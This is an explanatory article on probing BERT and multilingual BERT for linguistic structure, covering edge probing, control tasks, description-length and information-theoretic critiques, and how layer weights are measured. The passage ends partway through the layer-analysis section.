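# Probing BERT for linguistic structure: from layers in English BERT to grammatical relations in multilingual BERT

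## BERT, its layers and the grammar that researchers looked for

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each piece of a text. The researchers trained it to predict hidden words in plain text, without explicitly teaching it grammar. It still set records on tasks such as question answering, which would seem to require some grasp of who did what to whom. Over the next two years, researchers looked for grammar inside BERT. They usually used a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from the internal vectors of a larger model whose weights stay fixed.

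Much of the later discussion goes back to two papers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that linguistic tasks become solvable, layer by layer, in roughly the order that older language software performed them. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) reported that multilingual BERT encodes sentence structure in directions that are partly shared across languages. Both results depend heavily on the method of measurement, and the methods are hard to understand without some idea of what the vectors are and what counts as grammar here.

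### From word pieces to layers

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. A common word has its own entry, while a rare one is split into several pieces. Google's release notes, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), give the example of the name "Philammon", which becomes "phil", "##am" and "##mon". The hash marks mean that a piece belongs to the same word as the piece before it.

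BERT has a learned vector for each word piece in its vocabulary. It adds a second vector for the piece's position in the text and a third for which of two sentences the piece belongs to, then passes the sum to the first of its layers, which are stacked processing steps. The word-piece vectors themselves are usually called layer 0. They don't yet reflect context, so "bank" has the same vector in "bank deposit" as in "river bank".

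Every later layer revises all the vectors at once, in two steps. Self-attention comes first. For position i, the layer compares the vector there with the vector at every position j of the text and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are learned linear transformations of the vectors at i and j, and d is the length of q and k. The layer uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third transformation of the vectors over all positions, and adds the result to the vector at i. BERT-base runs twelve of these operations, called "attention heads", in parallel in each layer. (They are unrelated to the head of a phrase, a term used below.) In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds the result to that vector.

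Each step adds to a vector instead of replacing it, so information present at layer 3 may well survive at layer 9, which makes it hard to say which layer holds it. Attention spans the whole text from layer 1 onwards, so the design doesn't limit the lower layers to neighbouring words. Any orderly division of work between the layers is therefore a result of training.

Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the vector for "bank" in "I made a bank deposit" can depend on "deposit" as well as on the words before "bank". In GPT, OpenAI's model from the same year, each position can use only the words to its left.

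| Model | Layers | Numbers per vector | Attention heads per layer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 110 million | English |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 340 million | English |
| mBERT | 12 | 768 | 12 | 110 million (as listed) | 104 languages |

The last row is Multilingual BERT, or mBERT. Google trained it on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with one shared vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces and no information about which sentences were translations of each other. The model is larger than its listed parameter count, which Chi and colleagues repeat and which looks like a carry-over from BERT-base. At 768 parameters per word piece, the vocabulary alone takes about 92 million, and the rest of the BERT-base architecture adds more than 80 million. This discrepancy doesn't affect the findings about grammar.

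### Training without grammatical labels

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces in each training text. In their example, "my dog is hairy", the target is "hairy". They replaced the target with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. Because any visible word might be wrong or might have to be predicted, the model needs a context-dependent vector at every position, not only the masked ones. This helps probing, since probes use the vectors of ordinary, unmasked words.

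The original BERT was trained on a second task, next-sentence prediction. The model received two stretches of text and had to decide whether the second followed the first. In half the pairs it did, as when "he bought a gallon of milk" came after "the man went to the store". In the other half, the second text was chosen at random, such as "penguins are flightless". The finished model got 97 to 98% of the pairs right.

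The English corpus held 3.3 billion words, 800 million from books and 2.5 billion from Wikipedia, and training went over it about 40 times. The text had no grammatical labels such as "noun" or "subject". Grammar should still help a model predict missing words. In "the dogs in the garden [blank] barking", for example, the subject "dogs" calls for "are" rather than "is". But a model might also predict many words correctly from which words tend to occur together. Tenney and colleagues begin their pipeline paper by asking whether such models learn the abstractions people use to describe language or only complicated co-occurrence statistics.

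### The grammar in one sentence

Linguists can annotate the sentence "Maria praised Google because it hired her" in several ways, and a probe can be trained to predict each kind of annotation.

| Property | Words in question | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | hired | verb |
| Constituent | because it hired her | subordinate clause |
| Dependency | Maria, praised | subject |
| Entity type | Google | organisation |
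| Semantic role | praised, Google | the one who receives the praise |
| Coreference | Google, it | same entity |

A constituent is a group of words that acts as a unit, such as a noun phrase or a clause. A dependency is a link between two words. Semantic roles resemble dependencies but describe who does what, regardless of the sentence's grammar. For example, the door is the object in "Tom opened the door" and the subject in "the door opened", but it has the same role in both. Coreference is when two expressions refer to the same thing.

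In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) assembled eight probing tasks, with these six as the core. The other two are more unusual. Semantic proto-role labeling splits a role into separate properties, such as whether the person who pushes someone is aware of doing so. In relation classification, the task is to name the real-world relation between two things. For a sentence about water hammer pressure causing a burst, the right answer links "pressure" and "burst" as cause and effect.

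The tasks differ greatly in how much context they require. The word "Google" is nearly enough on its own to identify the entity type. The same study gives an example of hard coreference: "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy." Both nouns are plural, so "they" could grammatically refer to either, and only the meaning of the sentence favours "characters". Any ranking of tasks from low-level to high-level is therefore also, to some extent, a ranking from easy to hard.

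Much of the research on BERT concerns dependencies. A dependency links a word, the dependent, to the word it depends on, the head. Together, the links in a sentence form its dependency tree. In the example, "praised" is the root of the tree and has no head. "Maria" depends on it as subject, "Google" as object, and "hired" as the verb of an adverbial clause. "Because" depends on "hired" as the marker of that clause, "it" as subject, and "her" as object. Not counting the full stop, the sentence has seven words and six links.

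Tree distance measures how close two words are in the tree by counting the links on the path between them. "Google" and "because" are next to each other in the sentence, but the path between them runs from "Google" up to "praised", down to "hired" and on to "because", so their tree distance is three. "Praised" and "hired" are four words apart but joined by a single link. A model that tracked only word order would get the tree distance wrong for both pairs.

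People can disagree about how to draw such trees. Most of the work on BERT's dependencies follows Universal Dependencies (UD). *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes UD as an open community effort to annotate many languages consistently. UD treebanks (collections of sentences with their trees) record word boundaries, dictionary forms, parts of speech, grammatical features and dependency links, using the same scheme for Finnish as for Arabic. The scheme grew out of dependency labels from Stanford and Google. Version 2.5 covered 157 treebanks in 90 languages, according to *A Survey of Syntactic-Semantic Parsing Based on Constituent and Dependency Structures* (2020).

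Universal Dependencies (UD) annotates grammar consistently across languages, which lets researchers test whether mBERT treats a French subject like an English one. But people chose the annotation rules, and other choices were possible. In "Atmosphere is always fun", UD makes "fun" the head of "atmosphere". Another tradition would choose the verb "is", which would change the distances between words in the tree. A probe's score against UD trees therefore measures agreement with one defensible analysis of sentences, and a low score on some construction may be due to the convention as much as to the model.

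### The classical pipeline and its doubtful history

Before models like BERT, much language software worked as a chain of separate programs. Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit of 2014 is the usual example. In the classical pipeline, as Tenney and colleagues describe it, part-of-speech tagging comes first, followed by parsing (which finds the constituents or dependencies), entity recognition, semantic role labeling and coreference resolution.

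The order looked natural because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Once "hired" has been tagged as a verb, a parser can look for its subject and object. After it finds them, deciding who hired whom takes little extra work. And if Maria has been labeled a person and Google a company, a coreference program can use those labels to match "her" with Maria and "it" with Google.

"Her" is an object in "it hired her" and a possessive in "it hired her brother". The tagger has to choose between the two before the parser works out the structure that would show which is right, and a wrong choice carries over into every later program.

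Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, call it a "rather naïve view" of the field's history that there ever was one classical pipeline. Researchers on the first machine translation systems discussed separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but they held that each stage should leave as much ambiguity as possible to the next, for both speed and accuracy. By this account, the strict version appeared only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when language technologists' enthusiasm for classical logic combined with psychological theories of the mind as a set of modules. Its supporters started to soften it almost at once, with words like "incremental" and "highly flexible".

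Niu and colleagues give a short history to support their criticism of the pipeline claim about BERT, but their correction still seems fair. The ordering that BERT might have "rediscovered" comes from textbooks and is useful for comparing tasks, but it was not the settled practice of earlier generations.

### Why the encoder stays frozen

Probing examines a language model's internal vectors, whereas some other methods give the model tricky sentences and count its errors. A researcher runs sentences with known labels through BERT, stores the vectors from one or more layers, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. If the classifier predicts well on new sentences, researchers treat this as evidence that the vectors carry information about the labels.

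This process trains only the classifier. BERT is normally fine-tuned instead, which means adding an output layer and adjusting all the model's weights for the task. A fine-tuned BERT might label subjects very well because it learned to from the labels. When the encoder (the part of the model that produces the vectors, here all of BERT) is frozen, training the classifier doesn't change the vectors, so whatever the classifier finds in them must come from BERT's original training on plain text.

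Even when BERT is frozen, the classifier is trained on labels, and it can learn a lot from them without using context. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, where the only input is the word pieces. Most words usually appear as the same part of speech, and the classifier can learn which one. A score of, say, 95% at a higher layer would therefore be much less impressive than it sounds, so researchers are mainly interested in the improvement over a baseline like this.

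The same paper acknowledges two other limits of the method. A probe may miss a pattern in the vectors because the pattern has a form that the probe cannot detect. And when a probe does find a pattern, the result does not show whether or how BERT uses it.

### An ordering in earlier models

The idea that layers might specialise came from work on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT that combines a left-to-right language model with a separate right-to-left one. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared four models of this type. Two were LSTMs, which process words one after another; one had two layers and the other had four. The third was a Transformer, the design BERT uses, with six layers. The fourth was a sixteen-layer convolutional network, which combines nearby words through sliding windows.

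The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to predict parts of speech. Accuracy was between 97.2% and 97.4% for all the models, and the best layer was always near the bottom: the first in the LSTM, the second in the Transformer and the third in the convolutional network. For constituents, a linear classifier labelled every possible span of words using the vectors at its two ends. At the best layers, it achieved an F1 score (which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds) of nearly 80, against 18.1 for GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word. The best layers for constituents were at or above the best layers for parts of speech.

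The researchers tested coreference without training a probe. They took 904 sentences with a pronoun and its antecedent, removed the influence of the pronoun's immediate phrase from its vector, and picked the earlier noun with the most similar vector, provided it matched in number. This was right 52 to 57% of the time at the best layers, which were near the top of each model. Choosing the first noun that matches in number is right 47% of the time, so the margin is modest. Dropping the number requirement widens it, because the accuracy of the simple baselines falls by 12 to 14 points and that of the models by only two or three.

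Peters and colleagues concluded that the models capture word forms at the bottom, local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range meaning, such as coreference, higher up. The most persuasive evidence is that such different designs agree. The evidence about meaning is weaker than this summary suggests, because the layer-by-layer tests of it covered only pronouns within a single sentence and used a different procedure from the other tests. The claim about the bottom is also a little too simple, because the Transformer's word vectors also capture some meaning. On analogies that test meaning, such as Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway, they scored 48.8%, compared with 11.5% for the four-layer LSTM's.

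The four models did not include BERT, and three tasks were too few to make up a pipeline. BERT has up to 24 layers and combines left and right context in every layer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick started from the low-to-high ordering and set out to place all eight tasks along BERT's layers. They used a probing format that treats part-of-speech tagging and coreference as the same kind of problem.

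## Edge probing, and how much of the score belongs to the probe

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney and colleagues put their eight tasks into a common format. Each task is to decide which labels apply to a span of a sentence or to a pair of spans. The method is called edge probing because a labelled pair is an edge in a graph over the sentence.

### From frozen vectors to a score

In "Maria praised Google because it hired her", one such decision is what role "Google" plays in the praising. The researchers give the probe two spans (stretches of consecutive words), the verb "praised" and its argument "Google", and train it to predict the label. For a dependency, the spans are a word and its head. A part of speech, a constituent or an entity type needs only one span. Finding the spans is a large part of what a parser does, but the probe is given them, so its scores are not comparable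 with a parser's.

The frozen encoder processes the whole sentence and produces a vector for every token (a word or word piece). The probe first applies a linear projection that reduces each vector inside the two spans to 256 numbers. Each span has its own projection, so the probe can extract different information from a verb and from its argument.

It then condenses each span, however long, into a single vector r. If eᵢ is the projected vector of token i, and w is a vector that the probe learns in training, then

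zᵢ = w · eᵢ

aᵢ = softmaxᵢ(zᵢ)

r = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ

The softmax and the sum cover only the tokens inside the span. In "strawberry ice cream", for instance, the probe can learn to give "cream" most of the weight.

Finally, the probe joins the span vectors end to end and passes them to a small neural network, a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP outputs a separate probability for each label, so several labels can apply at once, as they do with semantic proto-roles. The researchers report a single F1 score over all the labels in a task.

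The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. To predict whether "Google" and "it" refer to the same thing, it receives the vectors for those two words but not those for "praised" or "hired". If it could use the whole sentence, it might learn from the labels to analyse the sentence itself. With this restriction, any information it uses about the surrounding words must come from the encoder, which stored it in the span vectors. Some earlier studies had compressed each sentence into one vector, which made it hard to tell whether information about a word was stored with that word or spread across the sentence.

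### What context added

Tenney and colleagues compared BERT with ELMo, GPT and CoVe, which is the encoder half of an English-German translation system. For each model, they also trained the probe on its context-free word vectors. The difference between the two scores measures how much context adds. For BERT, the probe used a learned weighted average of all the layers, which worked better than the top layer concatenated with the word-piece vectors.

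| Task | ELMo, gain from context | BERT-large, word pieces only | BERT-large, all layers | BERT-large, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 6.3 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | 15.4 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 13.6 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entity types | 3.5 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles, core | 19.0 | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
| Semantic roles, other | 8.8 | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
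| Coreference | 8.7 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles (first dataset) | 4.7 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles (second dataset) | 1.0 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Hard coreference | −0.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Relation classification | 22.1 | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

The researchers concluded that context helps mostly with syntax and much less with meaning. The best evidence comes from semantic roles. Core roles, such as who pushes and who gets pushed, follow the grammar closely, while the other roles include purpose and cause. Word vectors alone do about equally well on both kinds, so the comparison is fair, and ELMo's gain over them is more than twice as large for core roles as for the others. The small gains on parts of speech and entity types are less informative because word vectors alone leave little room for improvement. ELMo still removed 66% of the errors on parts of speech and 44%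 of those on entities.

The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT, which Tenney and colleagues added after their original submission. BERT-large gains as much on ordinary coreference as on dependencies. Its result on hard coreference is inconclusive, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Many examples in relation classification, the task with the largest gain, are easy to solve from a keyword such as "caused", although the task was meant to require meaning. Giving the word-vector probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence recovered more than 70% of ELMo's advantage.

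Two more baselines, tried only with ELMo, separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. The first kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones, so the encoder mixed neighbouring words together without having been trained to. It still clearly outperformed word vectors alone, though the trained weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's total gain. The second baseline gave the probe a convolutional layer, which combines each word vector with those of its nearest neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, this closed 72% of the gap between word vectors and full ELMo. With two, it closed 79% of the gap and matched ELMo on constituents.

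The trained encoder's advantage is clearest when a word is far from its head. The baselines labelled the dependency fairly well when the two words were adjacent, but did much worse as the distance grew. ELMo's score fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and pairs with eight words between them.

### Random labels as a control

The convolution learned how to use neighbouring words from the task's own labels, and this alone brought its score most of the way to ELMo's. The ordinary probe may also learn much of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They pointed out that if the vectors preserve everything about the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

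Their control task uses the same set of labels as the real task, but each word in the vocabulary gets one label at random and keeps it wherever it appears.

| Word | They | run | the | last | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | pronoun | verb | article | adjective | noun |
| Random label | adjective | article | noun | verb | article |

"Run" can be a verb or a noun, but the control task gives it the same random label in both uses. Because the label is random, the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. It can only guess the labels of words that did not occur in the training data. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

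Hewitt and Liang also built a control for finding each word's head in the dependency tree. For each word in the vocabulary, they again chose at random whether it would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. They tested both tasks on the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
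| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Finding heads | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding heads | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for word pairs, scores each pair by multiplying the two vectors through a single learned matrix. On parts of speech, the large MLP is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real labels but more than 20 points better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the vectors. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did. Hewitt and Liang judged that MLPs with hundreds of hidden units, then common in probing, were larger than necessary.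 The edge probe is an MLP of roughly this kind.

Linear probes aren't always the best choice, though. For finding heads, the large MLP beats the bilinear probe by more than three points, and the researchers took this to mean that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about trees.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, and earlier work had taken differences like this to favour the first. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read off the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. They describe the second layer as consistently more selective across all probes, but in their results the bilinear probe for finding heads is slightly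 more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

The layer comparison is suggestive, but a layer can have high selectivity simply because it retains less information about word identity, even if it represents parts of speech no better. Selectivity also depends heavily on the probe, ranging from 4.5 to 26.0 on the same ELMo vectors in the part-of-speech results above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That seems too strong, given how much selectivity changes with the size of the probe.

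Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the design of the control task. The best solution to that task is a lookup table that returns each word's label from the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at lookup. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words to know a language.

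Accuracy on random labels seems to depend on the language model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, though another test in the same study suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's own experiments, accuracy on random labels also varied with the vectors. The same linear probe got about 71% of the labels right on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second.

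Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the study focused on, all 50 probes did better than this control. Random word labels would not have ruled out the position shortcut, because a control only rules out a shortcut that also works on the control's labels.

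### Counting the cost of a good score

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, changed the measure instead of restricting the probe. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives the correct label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ) on seeing vector xᵢ, the labels cost

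L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits.

A label with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely part-of-speech tags would take about 5.5 bits.

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so the message must also convey the probe, directly or indirectly. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. She and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a second distribution β, which is broad for weights that need little precision and are therefore cheap to send. The total is

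L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The first term measures how far β differs from α and gives the code length of the probe. The second is the expected code length of the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both of them then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the result to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks of growing size, until Bob has all the labels. If there are K possible labels and the first block has t₁ of them, the cost is

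L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i+1)

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. A probe that does well after few examples gives a short code. One code thus charges for a complicated probe and the other for a large appetite for training data. Both are ways to make a label that is hard to extract cost more.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. Each cell below gives the result for real labels first and random labels second.

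| ELMo vectors | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones. Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" here. The probe does better on random labels because they depend only on the word, while a real part of speech can depend on context that word vectors lack. But memorising the random labels takes a more elaborate probe, which makes their code longer. In the variational version, training also removed unnecessary units from the probe. On the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real labels, and to 272 and 260 for random ones.

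Code length ranks ELMo's first layer above its second, as accuracy does, although selectivity suggests the opposite. Code length is also more dependable than accuracy. The first layer was more accurate with one random seed and the second with another, by margins of one or two tenths of a point, while the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

The same researchers then ran seven edge-probing tasks on trained ELMo and on ELMo with random weights above the word vectors. On parts of speech, the first layers differed by only about two points in accuracy (97.8% against 95.7%), but the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one. For constituents, the online code was 570 kilobits against 1,081. The trained model had the shorter code in every comparison except one. On coreference, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version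 of the second layer.

The random encoder's contribution is less clear. On constituents, the variational code length falls from 1,181 kilobits with word vectors to 877 with random mixing and 603 with trained layers, so random mixing accounts for about half of the saving. With the online code, it accounts for only about an eighth. The two codes nearly always rank the encoders in the same order, but they differ on the size of the gaps between them.

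Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, blamed the strong performance of random encoders largely on the test data. Many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can answer them by recalling the label. The researchers checked 17 edge-probing datasets and estimated that this would work for 45% of constituents, 71% of entity types in one corpus, and 3% of examples in relation classification. (Their figure for parts of speech in the same corpus, 98%, seems too high, given how many common English words have several possible tags.)

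Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these repeated items from the test data and compared BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, with randomly initialised versions. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the random encoders. When a linear probe was used to divide text into short phrases, BERT lost 12% of its accuracy and random BERT lost 25%. They conclude that description length isn't strictly necessary for telling trained and random encoders apart. Their evidence shows that cleaner test data would help, but it wouldn't completely replace description length, because removing the repeated items hurt the trained encoders slightly more when the task was to decide whether two words are linked at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, still uses description length.

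### Can an encoder add information?

Pimentel and colleagues had a more fundamental objection. People often describe probing as measuring how much information vectors contain about a linguistic property. Information theory already has a quantity for this, the mutual information between a label T and a vector R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's average cost per label, H_q(T|R), can never be lower than it. This gives a lower bound:

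I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complicated. Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task no longer holds, because a probe can learn the task only from information in the vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S alone, and no computation on S can add information about the labels T, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)). If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, and the same rule gives I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S). The two quantities are then equal, which means that BERT's vectors contain exactly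 as much information about grammar as the plain sentence does. The same would be true of a random encoder that never gives two sentences the same vectors.

The assumption of unique vectors seems reasonable because there are only countably many sentences, and two vectors of real numbers should very rarely be exactly equal. This argument ignores the limited precision of computers, however. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends a similar claim for models that process text from left to right, like GPT, but doesn't cover BERT.

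The theorem looks sound, but it concerns how much information the vectors contain, and few people doing probing were asking about that. An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, yet no one would expect a small classifier to find its subject. An encoder can change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another way to read Hewitt and Liang, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously, but they don't attempt a definition themselves. Description length is a reasonable candidate. Mutual information limits how far any probe can compress the labels, but description length also includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it can differ greatly between two sets of vectors with the same information.

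The researchers compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, in eleven languages. They trained 50 probes of varying size for each estimate. On parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT cannot leave more uncertainty than fastText, because its vectors also identify the word. The researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data, so even with powerful probes, the estimates partly reflect how easily a probe can extract the information.

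On dependency labels, BERT outperformed fastText in all eleven languages, with the largest gain, 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues present this as a modest advantage over a simple baseline. But the 12% is a share of the total uncertainty about the label, 4.48 bits, most of which fastText had already removed. The remaining uncertainty was 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT, so context more than halved the uncertainty left by the words alone.

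### Reading a probe score

After these exchanges, a probe score is best read as a relative measure of how easily a certain kind of probe, with a certain amount of labelled data, can extract a property from one set of vectors compared with another. Niu and colleagues similarly object that scores mix the knowledge in the vectors with the probe's ability to generalise and with chance. A large improvement over word vectors shows that the encoder has made context available, but an improvement over a random encoder is needed to show that training was responsible.

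By this standard, the evidence from ELMo is good. The trained encoder beats the random one on accuracy and almost always on code length, and its lead is largest where a dependency spans many words, which local mixing can't explain. BERT also makes large gains over word pieces, but Tenney and colleagues did not test a random version of it, so their results don't separate the effect of its training from the effect of its architecture.

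Comparisons between layers require the most caution. Accuracy and selectivity ranked ELMo's layers in opposite orders for parts of speech, even though ELMo has only two layers above its word vectors. A later method, conditional probing, addresses part of this problem by measuring what a layer adds to the word vectors. Before this method existed, Tenney, Das and Pavlick applied edge probing to BERT-large's layers, relying on the weights the probe learned for each layer and the change in its score as more layers became available.

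## Measuring at which layer each linguistic task is solved

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues took two measurements for each of eight tasks. They gave a probe access to all of BERT's layers and recorded how much weight it put on each one. They also trained a series of probes, starting with the word pieces alone and adding one layer at a time, and recorded how much the score rose with each addition. Each measurement gives an average layer number per task, and the claim about the pipeline is based on comparing these averages.

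### Eight tasks from four datasets

The probes use the same design as the researchers' earlier study, with BERT frozen. Most of the examples below also come from that study.

| Task | Dataset | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | OntoNotes 5.0 | "brand" in "it is a global brand" | noun |
| Constituents | OntoNotes 5.0 | "is a global brand" | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | English Web Treebank | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | subject |
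| Entity types | OntoNotes 5.0 | "Disney" | organisation |
| Semantic roles | OntoNotes 5.0 | "pushed" and "John" in "Mary pushed John" | the one pushed |
| Coreference | OntoNotes 5.0 | "Disney" and a later "it" | same entity |
| Semantic proto-roles | SPR1 | "endorsed" and "It" in "It endorsed the White House strategy" | aware, existed afterwards, and others |
| Relation classification | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | "Mary" and "work" in "Mary is walking to work" | entity and destination |

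OntoNotes is a large corpus in which annotators labelled the same sentences in several ways. It marks only coreferring pairs of mentions, so Tenney and colleagues used all other pairs of mentions as negative examples. The dependency data is web text annotated with Universal Dependencies trees, and the proto-role dataset SPR1 builds on the Penn Treebank, an older parsed corpus. The pipeline paper leaves out the hard coreference problems and the second proto-role dataset.

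Because the datasets differ, differences between tasks can partly reflect differences between the texts. For example, if constituents are identified at slightly lower layers than dependencies, the gap may come from differences between OntoNotes and the web treebank as well as between the two kinds of grammar.

### How heavily a probe draws on each layer

BERT-large supplies 25 vectors for every token, one from each of its 24 layers and one from layer 0. Joining them end to end would make the probe's input enormous. Tenney and colleagues took a weighted average instead, using a technique from ELMo. If hᵢ(ℓ) is the vector of token i at layer ℓ, and L is the number of layers, the probe receives

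hᵢ = γ [s(0) hᵢ(0) + s(1) hᵢ(1) + … + s(L) hᵢ(L)], with s = softmax(a)

The probe learns the numbers a(0) to a(L) and the overall scale γ from the training data, along with its other parameters. The softmax turns the a's into the mixing weights s, which are positive and sum to one. Each task has its own set, which adds only 26 parameters to a probe on BERT-large.

The researchers interpret a high weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. To summarise the weights in one number, they calculate the centre of gravity:

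centre of gravity = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + … + L·s(L)

For BERT-large, the result can be anywhere from 0 to 24. A probe that used only layer 12 would have a centre of gravity of 12, but so would a probe that gave every layer the same weight. The average can't tell a strong preference for the middle from no preference at all. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In bits, it is

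K(s) = Σ s(ℓ) log₂[(L + 1) s(ℓ)]

This is zero when all the weights are equal. With 25 layers it reaches its maximum, about 4.64, when one layer has all the weight.

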